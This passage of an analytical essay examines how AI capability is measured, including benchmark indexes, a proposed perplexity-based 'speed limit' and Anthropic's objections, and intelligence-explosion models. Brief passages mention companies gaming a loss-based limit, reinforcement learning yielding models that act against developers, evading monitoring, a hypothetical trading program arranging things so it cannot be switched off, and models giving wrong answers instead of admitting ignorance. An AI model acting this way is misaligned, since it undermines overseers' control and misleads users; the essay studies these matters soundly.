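We can also use the formula to estimate a model's capability from its score. Suppose model X has taken only WinoGrande and scored 80 per cent, while model Y has taken only the invented test and scored 30 per cent. X's capability is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Y's is 2.5 + ln(0.3/0.7)/3, or 2.22. Y ranks higher despite its much lower percentage, even though the two models have no test in common. We can compare them only because other models have taken both tests, which lets us estimate how much harder the second one is.

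Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what they would have had if every model had taken every test. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula explained 81 per cent of the variation on average.

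That is a good result for a method that gives each model only one number. But the number has a weakness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel found in every overall score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect make the method count it twice.

### How much do the gaps mean?

The zero and the unit of this scale are conventions, like those of the Celsius scale. Epoch AI stretches and shifts the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Capability on this scale has risen quite steadily, with the best models gaining about 0.55 a year in the original units.

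It is tempting to conclude that AI progresses in a straight line. However, the gaps on the scale have equal sizes only because Ho and colleagues chose a formula that depends on the difference between *C* and *D*. If we write *c* for e^*C* and *d* for e^*D*, the formula becomes

expected score = *c*^α / (*c*^α + *d*^α)

This version predicts the same scores as the original for every model on every test, so no benchmark result could favour either. Yet on the new scale GPT-4 has a capability of 4.95, GPT-4.5 has 8.08 and GPT-5 has 14.15. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is now almost twice as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, whereas on the old scale it was only slightly larger. A steady gain of 0.55 a year on the old scale becomes exponential growth of 73 per cent a year on the new one.

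*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar criticism and compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The data support a ranking of models much better than they support any claim about the shape of the curve, including Ho and colleagues' own finding that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

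The numbers are easier to interpret when they are tied to something outside the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with estimates of the longest software task each model is likely to finish, measured by the time a person would need for it. The two were closely related. Their equation gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. This translates the scores into a real unit, but the equation covers only software tasks and may not hold for anything else.

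### How many dimensions do the scores have?

Researchers can extract a general factor from AI models' benchmark scores, as psychologists do from people's scores on mental tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) did this for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, compared with about 46 per cent in Warne and Burningham's human samples.

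Other data give similar figures. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a single factor explained almost 70 per cent of the variance in a large set of models' answers, and that two more factors may have been larger than chance would produce. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains, and the first factor explained 81.5 per cent of the variance, or 81.4 per cent without story-writing.

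The lowest figure comes from a more varied set of tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which Greg Burnham wrote in 2025, covers benchmarks created since 2023, including tests of understanding video and of operating a computer. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it is close to a plain average. (Most models had taken only some of the tests, and Burnham filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models.)

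Burnham then looked at the second component, which was high for models that were good at long computer tasks but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. When he showed the weights to a colleague, she or he immediately recognised them as a description of Claude. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's. The component was only borderline statistically significant, but it matched what Anthropic was known to be working on. Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming test than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test of recognising places from pictures.

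Smaller correlations between tests also remain after accounting for the general factor. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), scores on two benchmarks that both contain mathematics were more closely correlated than the general factor could explain. Scores on a test of common sense and a test of truthfulness were less closely correlated than it would predict, perhaps because a model that learns what people usually say also learns their misconceptions.

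Researchers have found different numbers of factors. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in the results of 29 models and called them reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. David Ilić found only one that same year, and Yangjun Ruan and colleagues needed several components in 2024. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the tests. Factor analysis can find only abilities that the tests cover. Psychologists spent decades assembling a set of tests that covered most of human intelligence, but nobody has done the same for AI, and the right set for AI may differ from the one for people.

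### Why would one factor be so strong?

AI systems appear to differ mainly along one dimension partly because these studies mix old models with new ones. Suppose two models from one year score (20, 30) and (30, 20) on tests of programming and vision, and two from a later year score (70, 80) and (80, 70). Within each year, the model that is better at programming is worse at vision. But across all four models the two scores correlate at 0.92, and the first principal component accounts for 96 per cent of the variance.

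Epoch AI gives the same warning about its correlations, since models separated by years differ on almost any task. This effect alone could account for the correlations. If differences between generations make up three quarters of the variance in every test, and abilities are unrelated within a generation, then any two tests will correlate at 0.75. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age, because testing toddlers and adults together would also produce a very large general factor.

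An index of general capability clearly separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, but it is much less useful for choosing between the leading models at any one time. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were all within about 0.2 units of one another, which is roughly four months of progress. When models are that close in general capability, their specialities can matter more.

The models are also not independent. Nearly all of them use the same kind of neural network and learn from overlapping collections of text. Developers often release several versions of one model, and they train some models on the output of stronger ones. So 156 models provide less evidence than 156 unrelated people would. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) therefore describes the analogy between models and people taking a test as mathematical "rather than cognitive".

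The result also depends on the choice of systems and tests. Ho and colleagues left out systems heavily tuned for one benchmark, because they wanted to measure general capability. That was reasonable, but it means the result can't be assumed to hold for AI in general. Chess programs and self-driving software are AI systems too, and adding them would weaken the common factor. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which developers have all been trying to improve. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* concludes that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing, and offers its own set of more basic and distinct tasks.

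Burnham describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each separately because their customers want them all. The deep world resembles Spearman's theory of human intelligence, but the contingent world has no close parallel in psychology because human abilities aren't designed.

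The history of AI contains examples of both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Language models learned only to predict text, then beat specialised programs at translation, summarising and many other tasks. Burnham considers Claude's unusual profile of abilities weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks the amount developers spend on practice material for particular industries is stronger evidence, though that material might turn out to improve other skills too.

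A good experiment would be to give the models an unusual test that no developer had prepared for and see whether the general factor predicted the results. This is hard because outsiders do not know what the models were trained on. The answer matters for forecasts because, if the general factor depends on developers investing in many skills at once, AI can still improve at nearly everything, but somebody has to pay for each improvement, and progress will be broad only as long as the investment lasts.

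### Two models with the same score

Models with similar overall scores can behave very differently. In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis took the factual questions that each leading model failed to answer correctly and reported the percentage on which the model gave a wrong answer rather than admitting that it did not know.

| Model | Developer | Share of those questions on which it guessed |
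|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, the first answers 59 per cent wrongly, or about 24, and the second answers 4 per cent wrongly, or about two. Both decline to answer the rest. A test that counts only correct answers would score both at 60, but 28 per cent of the first model's answers are false, compared with 3 per cent of the second's. For a doctor or a lawyer who cannot check every answer, this difference may matter more than several points on an index.

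Some researchers therefore prefer to keep many scales, such as the 18 that Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and their colleagues use. They define a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. Ho and colleagues relate capability to difficulty in the same way, but in effect they draw one S-shaped curve for each model instead of 18. A question that needs specialist chemistry but hardly any reasoning ranks high on one scale and low on another, so a model's profile across the scales can help predict which questions it will fail, while a single index can predict only how many.

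*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and gives the ten scores behind GPT-5's average of 58. The separate scores are more informative than the average. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 40 for retrieving what it had learned (which includes not making facts up), and zero for storing long-term memories.

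These profiles are compatible with a strong general factor, because that factor reflects only differences between models. It leaves out any ability that all models lack, just as *g* leaves out abilities that nearly everyone has. If no model can form lasting memories, the index will not reflect that limitation.

Longer lists of scores also have a drawback, because anyone who wants to know which of two models is more capable overall may still have to decide how much weight to give each score. A single index is useful for following progress over many years, when the best new models improve on the old ones at most things. A model's profile of separate scores is a better guide to whether to trust it with a particular job.

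### Perplexity as a speed limit

How to measure AI became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's preferred measure was *perplexity*, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ".

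Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Before each word or part of a word in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If the model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the *loss*.

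Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that modern AI gets its intelligence from one simple process, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and that most other techniques only harness what pretraining has produced. If he is right, a measure of prediction comes close to measuring the single ability of Burnham's deep world.

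The figures he released partly support his view. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that lower losses have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and that the measure has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

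However, nobody could have worked out from the losses what the models would be able to do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky commented, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". This is a problem for a safety limit, which is meant to stop companies before a model acquires dangerous abilities.

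Perplexity is also a strange way to measure superiority to people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next piece of a text than even fairly small language models of the time. By this measure, language models had overtaken us before ChatGPT came out, even though they still failed at simple arithmetic. Perplexity can rank models, but it doesn't measure how far they exceed people in the abilities that worry OpenAI.

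Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the losses of Anthropic's own models, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. In the second stage, *reinforcement learning*, a model practises tasks such as solving science problems or writing code, and the training rewards good results. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples, which are all OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which should make it more capable, yet it scored 137 and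 o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates rank the four models in the same order as Anthropic's index does.

The two measures also differ on when AI made progress. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining losses hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 was already more than one unit ahead of GPT-4. Someone who looked only at the loss would have thought AI was barely improving in the years when models learned to reason through long problems. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the losses began to drop about seven times faster in early 2026.

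Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. OpenAI's test text, for instance, comes from its own computer code, so a company could keep similar code out of pretraining and teach it to the model in the second stage. Even without cheating, companies' models are difficult to compare. Mowshowitz points out that models divide text into different units and learn from different data, and either difference can change the score.

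Perplexity rewards confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose a model choosing between two continuations always gives the right one a probability of 0.51. It picks correctly every time, and its perplexity is 1.96. A second model gives the right one 0.99 nine times out of ten but only 0.4 the tenth time, when it picks wrongly. Lower perplexity is better, so the second model scores far better at 1.11 despite making more mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves in general that the measure will not always select the more accurate model. Real models trained on similar data rarely differ in this way, but a company that wanted to evade a limit could try to build one that did.

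The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would give companies an incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. The effort that goes into so many environments also suggests that reinforcement learning belongs at least partly to Burnham's contingent world, where a measure of one general ability would miss much of the progress.

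Besides loss, Kaplan would track how capable a model is once all its training is finished, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The first measure is itself an index, so it requires choosing tests and deciding how to weight them. The other two are specific abilities that could make a model dangerous even if its overall score were modest.

Regulators could set a separate limit for each of the four measures, without combining them into one number, and require a pause when a model reached any limit. Someone would still have to decide where to set each one. OpenAI's statement proposes tying the first limit to whether people can still monitor what the models do, but it does not give a figure, name anyone to check compliance or explain what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

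## Does the prediction of superintelligence need a single scale?

A regulator can limit several abilities without combining them into one number, and a forecaster may not need such a number either. In his 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, however, Davis argued that Bostrom's prediction depends heavily on one. He accused Bostrom of treating intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single, well-defined value, and pointed to the book's differential equations for how intelligence grows. He expected Bostrom to call this a simplification that makes the analysis concrete, but thought that without it Bostrom has much less reason to expect a quick step from human to superhuman intelligence.

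### What Bostrom conceded

Bostrom did call the single scale a simplification. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who answered Davis in 2015, quotes a note in the book where Bostrom writes that one could instead represent a mind's abilities "as a hypersurface in a multidimensional space". If we sorted tasks by subject and difficulty, for example, a mind's performance would form a landscape with peaks and valleys. A hypersurface is the same thing with more ways of sorting the tasks.

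Bostrom makes a similar concession in his remark about an AI with an IQ of 6,455. He adds that such an AI might have less general intelligence than an ordinary adult, because it could be a bundle of special-purpose programs that solve test questions superbly and do little else. He also says his equations are only for illustration. In one of them, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, and he notes that the equation would stop applying as the machine approached the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

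These passages show what Bostrom believed, but Davis was asking whether the argument needs a single scale. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a mostly sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses whether Bostrom only paid lip service to the many dimensions of intelligence while relying on one. It concludes that his chapter on the speed of the transition to superintelligence would have been stronger with models that used several dimensions.

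Bensinger replies that Bostrom's case rests on five questions, none of which involves a total score. Will the first superintelligence come from AI that improves itself? Will some particular ability drive the improvement? Will gains in that ability speed up or keep stalling? Will other important abilities improve with it? How fast will this happen? He expects such an AI to have uneven abilities, since skill in electrical engineering would help it achieve far more goals than skill in impressionist painting would.

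Bensinger compares Bostrom to a Sumerian merchant who sees, soon after the invention of writing, that good ideas lead to more good ideas. The merchant predicts that writing will make "society's knowledge level" rise faster and faster. This would have been a good prediction even though no such quantity exists. The example supports Bensinger on the direction of change, but less so on its speed, Davis's main complaint, because the merchant could not have said whether the rise would take a century or five thousand years.

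### An explosion without intelligence

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first sets out this argument with a single measure of intelligence. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, which makes sense only if the gaps between minds have sizes. He then restates the argument without mentioning intelligence. It needs three assumptions:

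1. There is an ability, G, such that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
2. People can create systems that have more G than people do.
3. Some other ability that we care about, H, goes up whenever G goes up by enough.

If all three hold, G will grow explosively, and H will grow with it, unless a disaster prevents this or somebody decides not to build the next system. Chalmers suggests that G could be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

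Suppose each generation of machines is 10 per cent better at programming than the one that built it. The 49th generation will be more than 100 times better than the original programmers. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total improvement will never exceed about 21 per cent. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, and the philosopher David Thorstad has since made them central to his case against an intelligence explosion.

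This version still needs a scale for G on which "10 per cent better" means something, because the first assumption compares proportions. H needs only an order, because the third assumption is just that enough G will produce any given level of H. The argument also works for more than one H. Each ability on a long list can have its own threshold of G, and a machine whose G passes the highest threshold will beat people at everything on the list, so nobody has to decide how much one ability counts against another.

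Chalmers therefore replaces a scale for all of intelligence with a scale for one skill. He then has to assume that other abilities rise with that skill, which he calls "a substantive open question". The general factor in human test scores can't settle it, since correlations among people need not hold among machines. He also offers a weaker assumption that would be enough, which is that a machine lacking some ability, such as comforting people, might still be able to design one that has it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on AI that improves AI, still lists it as unsettled whether advances in AI research will carry over to broader abilities. It adds that gains over a few generations do not show that the acceleration will last.

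Programming may also be the wrong choice for G. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, lists the belief that AI research is just programming among the common mistakes. Ord says that even instantaneous programming might not bring advanced AI much closer. If programming takes half of a research team's time, for instance, eliminating it only doubles the team's speed. But he finds an intelligence explosion quite plausible if AI can do everything that human researchers do.

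G would then be skill at AI research, which itself combines several skills, including programming, choosing experiments and interpreting results. As with intelligence, these skills have to be weighted, but here the weight of each depends on how much it contributes to building a better system. Researchers could in principle measure that contribution, whereas how much music should count against mathematics in "intelligence" is a matter of taste.

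### Virtually all domains

The prediction that machines will reach superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, doesn't require a single scale, because a machine would only have to greatly exceed humans in nearly every field. The word "greatly" means that the size of the gap matters, but only within each field. We can say that one program wins 99 out of 100 chess games against another, or that a proof takes one mathematician a week and another a year, without comparing chess with mathematics.

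Yudkowsky and Soares take this position in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reject the picture of intelligence as a fluid that researchers can keep pumping out of the ground, and they accept that progress may run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they see no reason why those should lie just above human ability. Human intelligence also has many limits, yet it was enough to reach the moon. Their argument shows that a machine could be limited in many ways and still far surpass us. The number of dimensions intelligence has, however, has little to do with whether anyone will build such a machine.

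A machine may not even need near-dominance to be dangerous. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that the only fields that matter for an intelligence explosion are those that help a system improve itself. Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers": amplifying intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A machine could excel at all six and still be bad at other things, such as writing poetry. A commenter in the reading group *Superintelligence 6* imagines a program that can only trade shares. It arranges its investments so that many powerful firms make money while it runs and would be ruined if it were switched off. Such a program would be hard to stop, although nobody would call it superintelligent.

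### How far is it from a mouse to Einstein?

Many people expect machines to pass us quickly because of a different claim, that the differences between humans are small on the full scale of intelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes two diagrams. The first shows the everyday scale of intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. The second adds a mouse and a chimpanzee, and places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side near the left of a line that extends far to the right. If this is correct, a machine that has progressed from the mouse's level to the village idiot's has very little further to go to reach Einstein's.

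The claim compares the sizes of two gaps, so it needs at least an interval scale. Yudkowsky measures distance "in the space of brain designs". Einstein and the idiot have the same parts in their brains, and he says that a chimp couldn't tell the two men apart. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had a unit of measurement that could settle the disagreement.

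In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander explains how forecasts of AI progress depend on the way minds are spaced along the scale. Suppose AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimp in 2030. Someone who spaces minds evenly will expect it to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's spacing, which puts the average person and Einstein very close together, AI might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

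Alexander once found this convincing, but he shows how easily the spacing can change. The encephalisation quotient is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimp to person is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Alexander also invents a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On that scale, Einstein is further above the average person than the average person is above a mouse. Alexander finds this hard to believe but can't rule it out.

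Similarity in brain design might also be a poor guide to how much work an engineer has to do. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, whom Alexander quotes, argues that people differ partly because each generation acquires new harmful mutations. We can often make a machine worse by breaking a part at random, but this doesn't show how hard the machine was to design or how to make it better.

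A more practical way to measure the human range is to count the years AI took to cross it. Go programs took more than 30 years to get from human beginner level to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). The table adds StarCraft, a strategy video game (AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020), and ImageNet, a test of naming what is in a photograph (AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

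| Task | Time to reach a beginner or untrained person | Time from there to the top of the range measured |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | over 14 years | 3 years |
| Go | at most 19 years | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | almost none | about 21 years |

AI Impacts reports that programs took about 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman play in chess, and over 30 years in English draughts. Only progress on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, fits Yudkowsky's picture, in which machines take a long time to reach the human range and then pass through it quickly.

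Years are a real unit, but the number of years a field takes depends on how fast it progresses as well as how far it has to go. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that early chess programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth. Looking one move further multiplies the work, so exponentially faster computers produced only steady gains. Progress can be much faster with a better method. In September 2015 no Go program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. Mice don't play Go, so the first column of the table doesn't measure the distance from mouse to person either.

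Alexander also considers an explanation of why machines might cross the human range slowly that doesn't depend on distance along a single scale. A self-driving car may have better reflexes than any human driver but cope badly with ice or animals on the road. Its overall performance can stay inside the human range for years while it overtakes us at one part of driving after another. If other tasks are like this, we should expect a slow crossing when abilities have many dimensions.

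The forecast that machines will eventually surpass people doesn't depend on how close the village idiot is to Einstein. Daniel Reeves of AGI Friday, who had defended a version of Yudkowsky's picture, came to think that it mostly doesn't matter whether AI leaps across the human range or moves through it smoothly. He fears the situation at the end, though he suggests that a smoother passage might give people more chances to shut the AI down.

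### The growth equation

The equations that Davis objected to start from this one:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first people supply all the effort. As the system gets better, it can supply more of the effort itself, so *O* may grow with *I*.

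Suppose recalcitrance stays constant. If *O* is proportional to *I*, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, where *c* is a constant. Its solution is exponential growth:

*I* = *I*₀ × e^(*ct*)

where *I*₀ is the starting level. Now suppose that *O* is proportional to *I*², perhaps because a more intelligent system also obtains more computers to run on. Then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*². This means that 1/*I* falls at the constant rate *c*, so

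*I* = *I*₀ / (1 − *cI*₀*t*)

When *t* reaches 1/(*cI*₀), the bottom of the fraction is zero and *I* is infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a *singularity*. In the table, *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 1 a year.

| Years | *I* if *O* is constant | *I* if *O* is proportional to *I* | *I* if *O* is proportional to *I*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
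| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

Benthall shows that the growth of intelligence also depends heavily on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance, too, rises in proportion to *I*, because the easy discoveries come first, it cancels the growth in *O* in the second case, and intelligence grows linearly. He says that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. That is not quite fair, since Bostrom warns that recalcitrance would not stay constant because of physical limits. But Benthall is right that the book gives no units for *I*, *O* or *R*.

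Without units, nobody can say which column of the table applies. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* asks how much smarter a faster computer is. Doubling its speed might let it compute twice as many square roots in the same time, but forecast the weather only a fixed number of days further ahead. Each doubling would then double its intelligence by the first measure and add a constant amount by the second.

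A change of scale can turn exponential growth into a straight line, as with the capability index for language models and with chess ratings. The full version of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of their strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A gain of 400 Elo points always multiplies those odds by ten. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, so their strength has grown roughly exponentially.

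The singularity in the last column is harder to remove. The logarithm of *I* also becomes infinite at the end of the first year. Ord shows that if two measures always grow without limit together, they become infinite at the same time. But some measures stay finite. If we use *I*/(1 + *I*), the last column becomes 0.5, 0.67, 0.91, 0.99 and 1. In Ord's own example, the interval between a machine's mistakes grows until it is infinite, while the percentage of tasks it gets right only rises to 100.

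So the equation's most extreme prediction holds under many changes of scale, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to come true. Researchers who use these models typically expect the curve to fit for a while and then fail. They do expect a period of very rapid growth, but how rapid it looks depends on the scale.

Ord also finds that a singularity is harder to reach than the smooth equation suggests, because AI systems improve in steps. If each generation takes a year and raises the level from *I* to *I* + *I*², a level that starts at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is very fast, but every value is finite, whereas the smooth version of the same rule becomes infinite after one year. A singularity requires the time between generations to shrink rapidly towards zero. For example, if the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long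 as the one before, infinitely many will fit into four years.

Ord thinks real generations can't shrink that far. Changing the software around a model may take seconds, but designing a better training run takes months and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. He suggests governments could require the leading companies to report how long each generation takes. These reports would provide a useful warning without a scale of intelligence, because the length of a generation is measured in months.

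### More than one ability

The Forum post proposes reading *I* as a list of abilities, each with its own recalcitrance. It still expects a fast takeoff, unless all the abilities that help to improve the system get stuck. A small example shows how such a takeoff could happen, and how a single bottleneck might be enough to prevent it. Suppose AI research needs programming, *P*, and skill at designing experiments, *E*. Neither improves itself, but each helps to improve the other:

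d*P*/d*t* = 0.5*E* and d*E*/d*t* = 0.5*P*

If *P* starts at 1 and *E* at 3, both reach about 40 after six years and keep growing exponentially. Every ability on the list grows explosively, even though nobody has combined them into a total.

Growth eventually becomes linear instead of explosive if a third factor, *S*, such as the supply of experimental equipment, stays fixed at 3. Each skill now improves at half the level of *S* or of the other skill, whichever is lower. After six years *P* is 10 and *E* is about 11, and from then on each gains 1.5 a year.

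Davis was therefore wrong if he thought that an explosion requires intelligence to have one dimension, but he was right that the conclusion is less certain if intelligence has many. We then need to know how each quantity affects the others, rather than only how one quantity affects its own growth, and a single quantity that fails to improve may be enough to hold back the rest. The example also assigns numbers to *P* and *E*, and their growth curves depend on those numbers just as the curve for *I* depends on the numbers assigned to it.

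### What could the equation measure?

Economists who model the process usually avoid intelligence altogether. In one such model, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which Ord describes, AI can already do research as well as people, and the growing quantity *A* is how much work it does with a given amount of computing. Twice the efficiency then provides twice the research labour. If the amount of computing is fixed, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to

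*A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ is at most 1, and lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The parameter β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The model leads to a singularity whenever λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the power is 1.2 and *A* becomes infinite in a finite time. If β is 0.9 instead, the power is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

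Efficiency has real units, so Davis's objection doesn't apply to this version. But Ord points out that it describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He doubts that even unlimited computing would make current kinds of AI good at everything. Much of their recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and they may stop improving where answers can't be checked this way. He has the same reservation about measuring AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete. A model that never failed at such tasks, however long, might still be less creative than a person or slower to learn from examples.

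Benthall looks at a different skill, prediction, and reaches the opposite conclusion. He considers four ways for a system to predict better. It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions, because only data can correct them. It can get better data, but only by interacting with the outside world. He concludes that a system can't improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself.

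That may be true of a program that can't get more hardware or data, but AI developers buy chips and collect data, and Benthall admits that he doesn't know how hard it is to get better data. He also doesn't establish how close people are to the limits he describes. A machine could stop improving when it reaches the limit of its hardware and still predict far better than we do.

### Which claims survive

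| Claim | What it needs | Without a single scale |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will outdo people in virtually all domains | Near-dominance | Makes sense as it is |
| They will do so by wide margins | A measure of gaps within each domain | Makes sense where there is such a measure |
| AI that improves AI will get better at nearly everything | A measure of research skill, and other abilities that rise with it | Makes sense, but only evidence can show that the abilities rise together |
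| The step from an ordinary person to Einstein is tiny beside the step from a mouse to a person | An interval scale | True on some measures and false on others |
| Intelligence will grow exponentially | A scale with meaningful gaps | Has no definite meaning |

Davis's criticism is strongest against the last two claims, which make a rapid change seem natural. The claim that machines will surpass people doesn't depend on either of them.

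We can also forecast the speed of progress from human-level AI to superintelligence without a scale of intelligence, by measuring it in calendar time as Bostrom does. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. To apply these categories, we need only a list of tasks for each of the two stages and the date when a machine can first do all the tasks on each list.

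The evidence for a short interval then has to come from the pace of research. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, we would get a decade of progress every year, whatever scale we used and even if the curve kept its old shape. But some of the improvements Bostrom expected to come quickly may already have been made by the time AI reaches human level. Members of the *Superintelligence 6* reading group doubted that a new human-level AI would leap ahead by reading the whole internet, because its developers would probably have had it read most of the internet to reach that level.

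## Have machines passed people, and will they do so in almost everything?

By December 2026, machines had passed people in some fields. They had not done so in virtually all fields, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. It is harder to say whether they lead in most fields, because there is no agreed list of fields and "people" can mean the average adult, a trained professional, the best specialist alive or everyone who has ever worked on a problem. The answer also depends on how much help the machine had from an expert.

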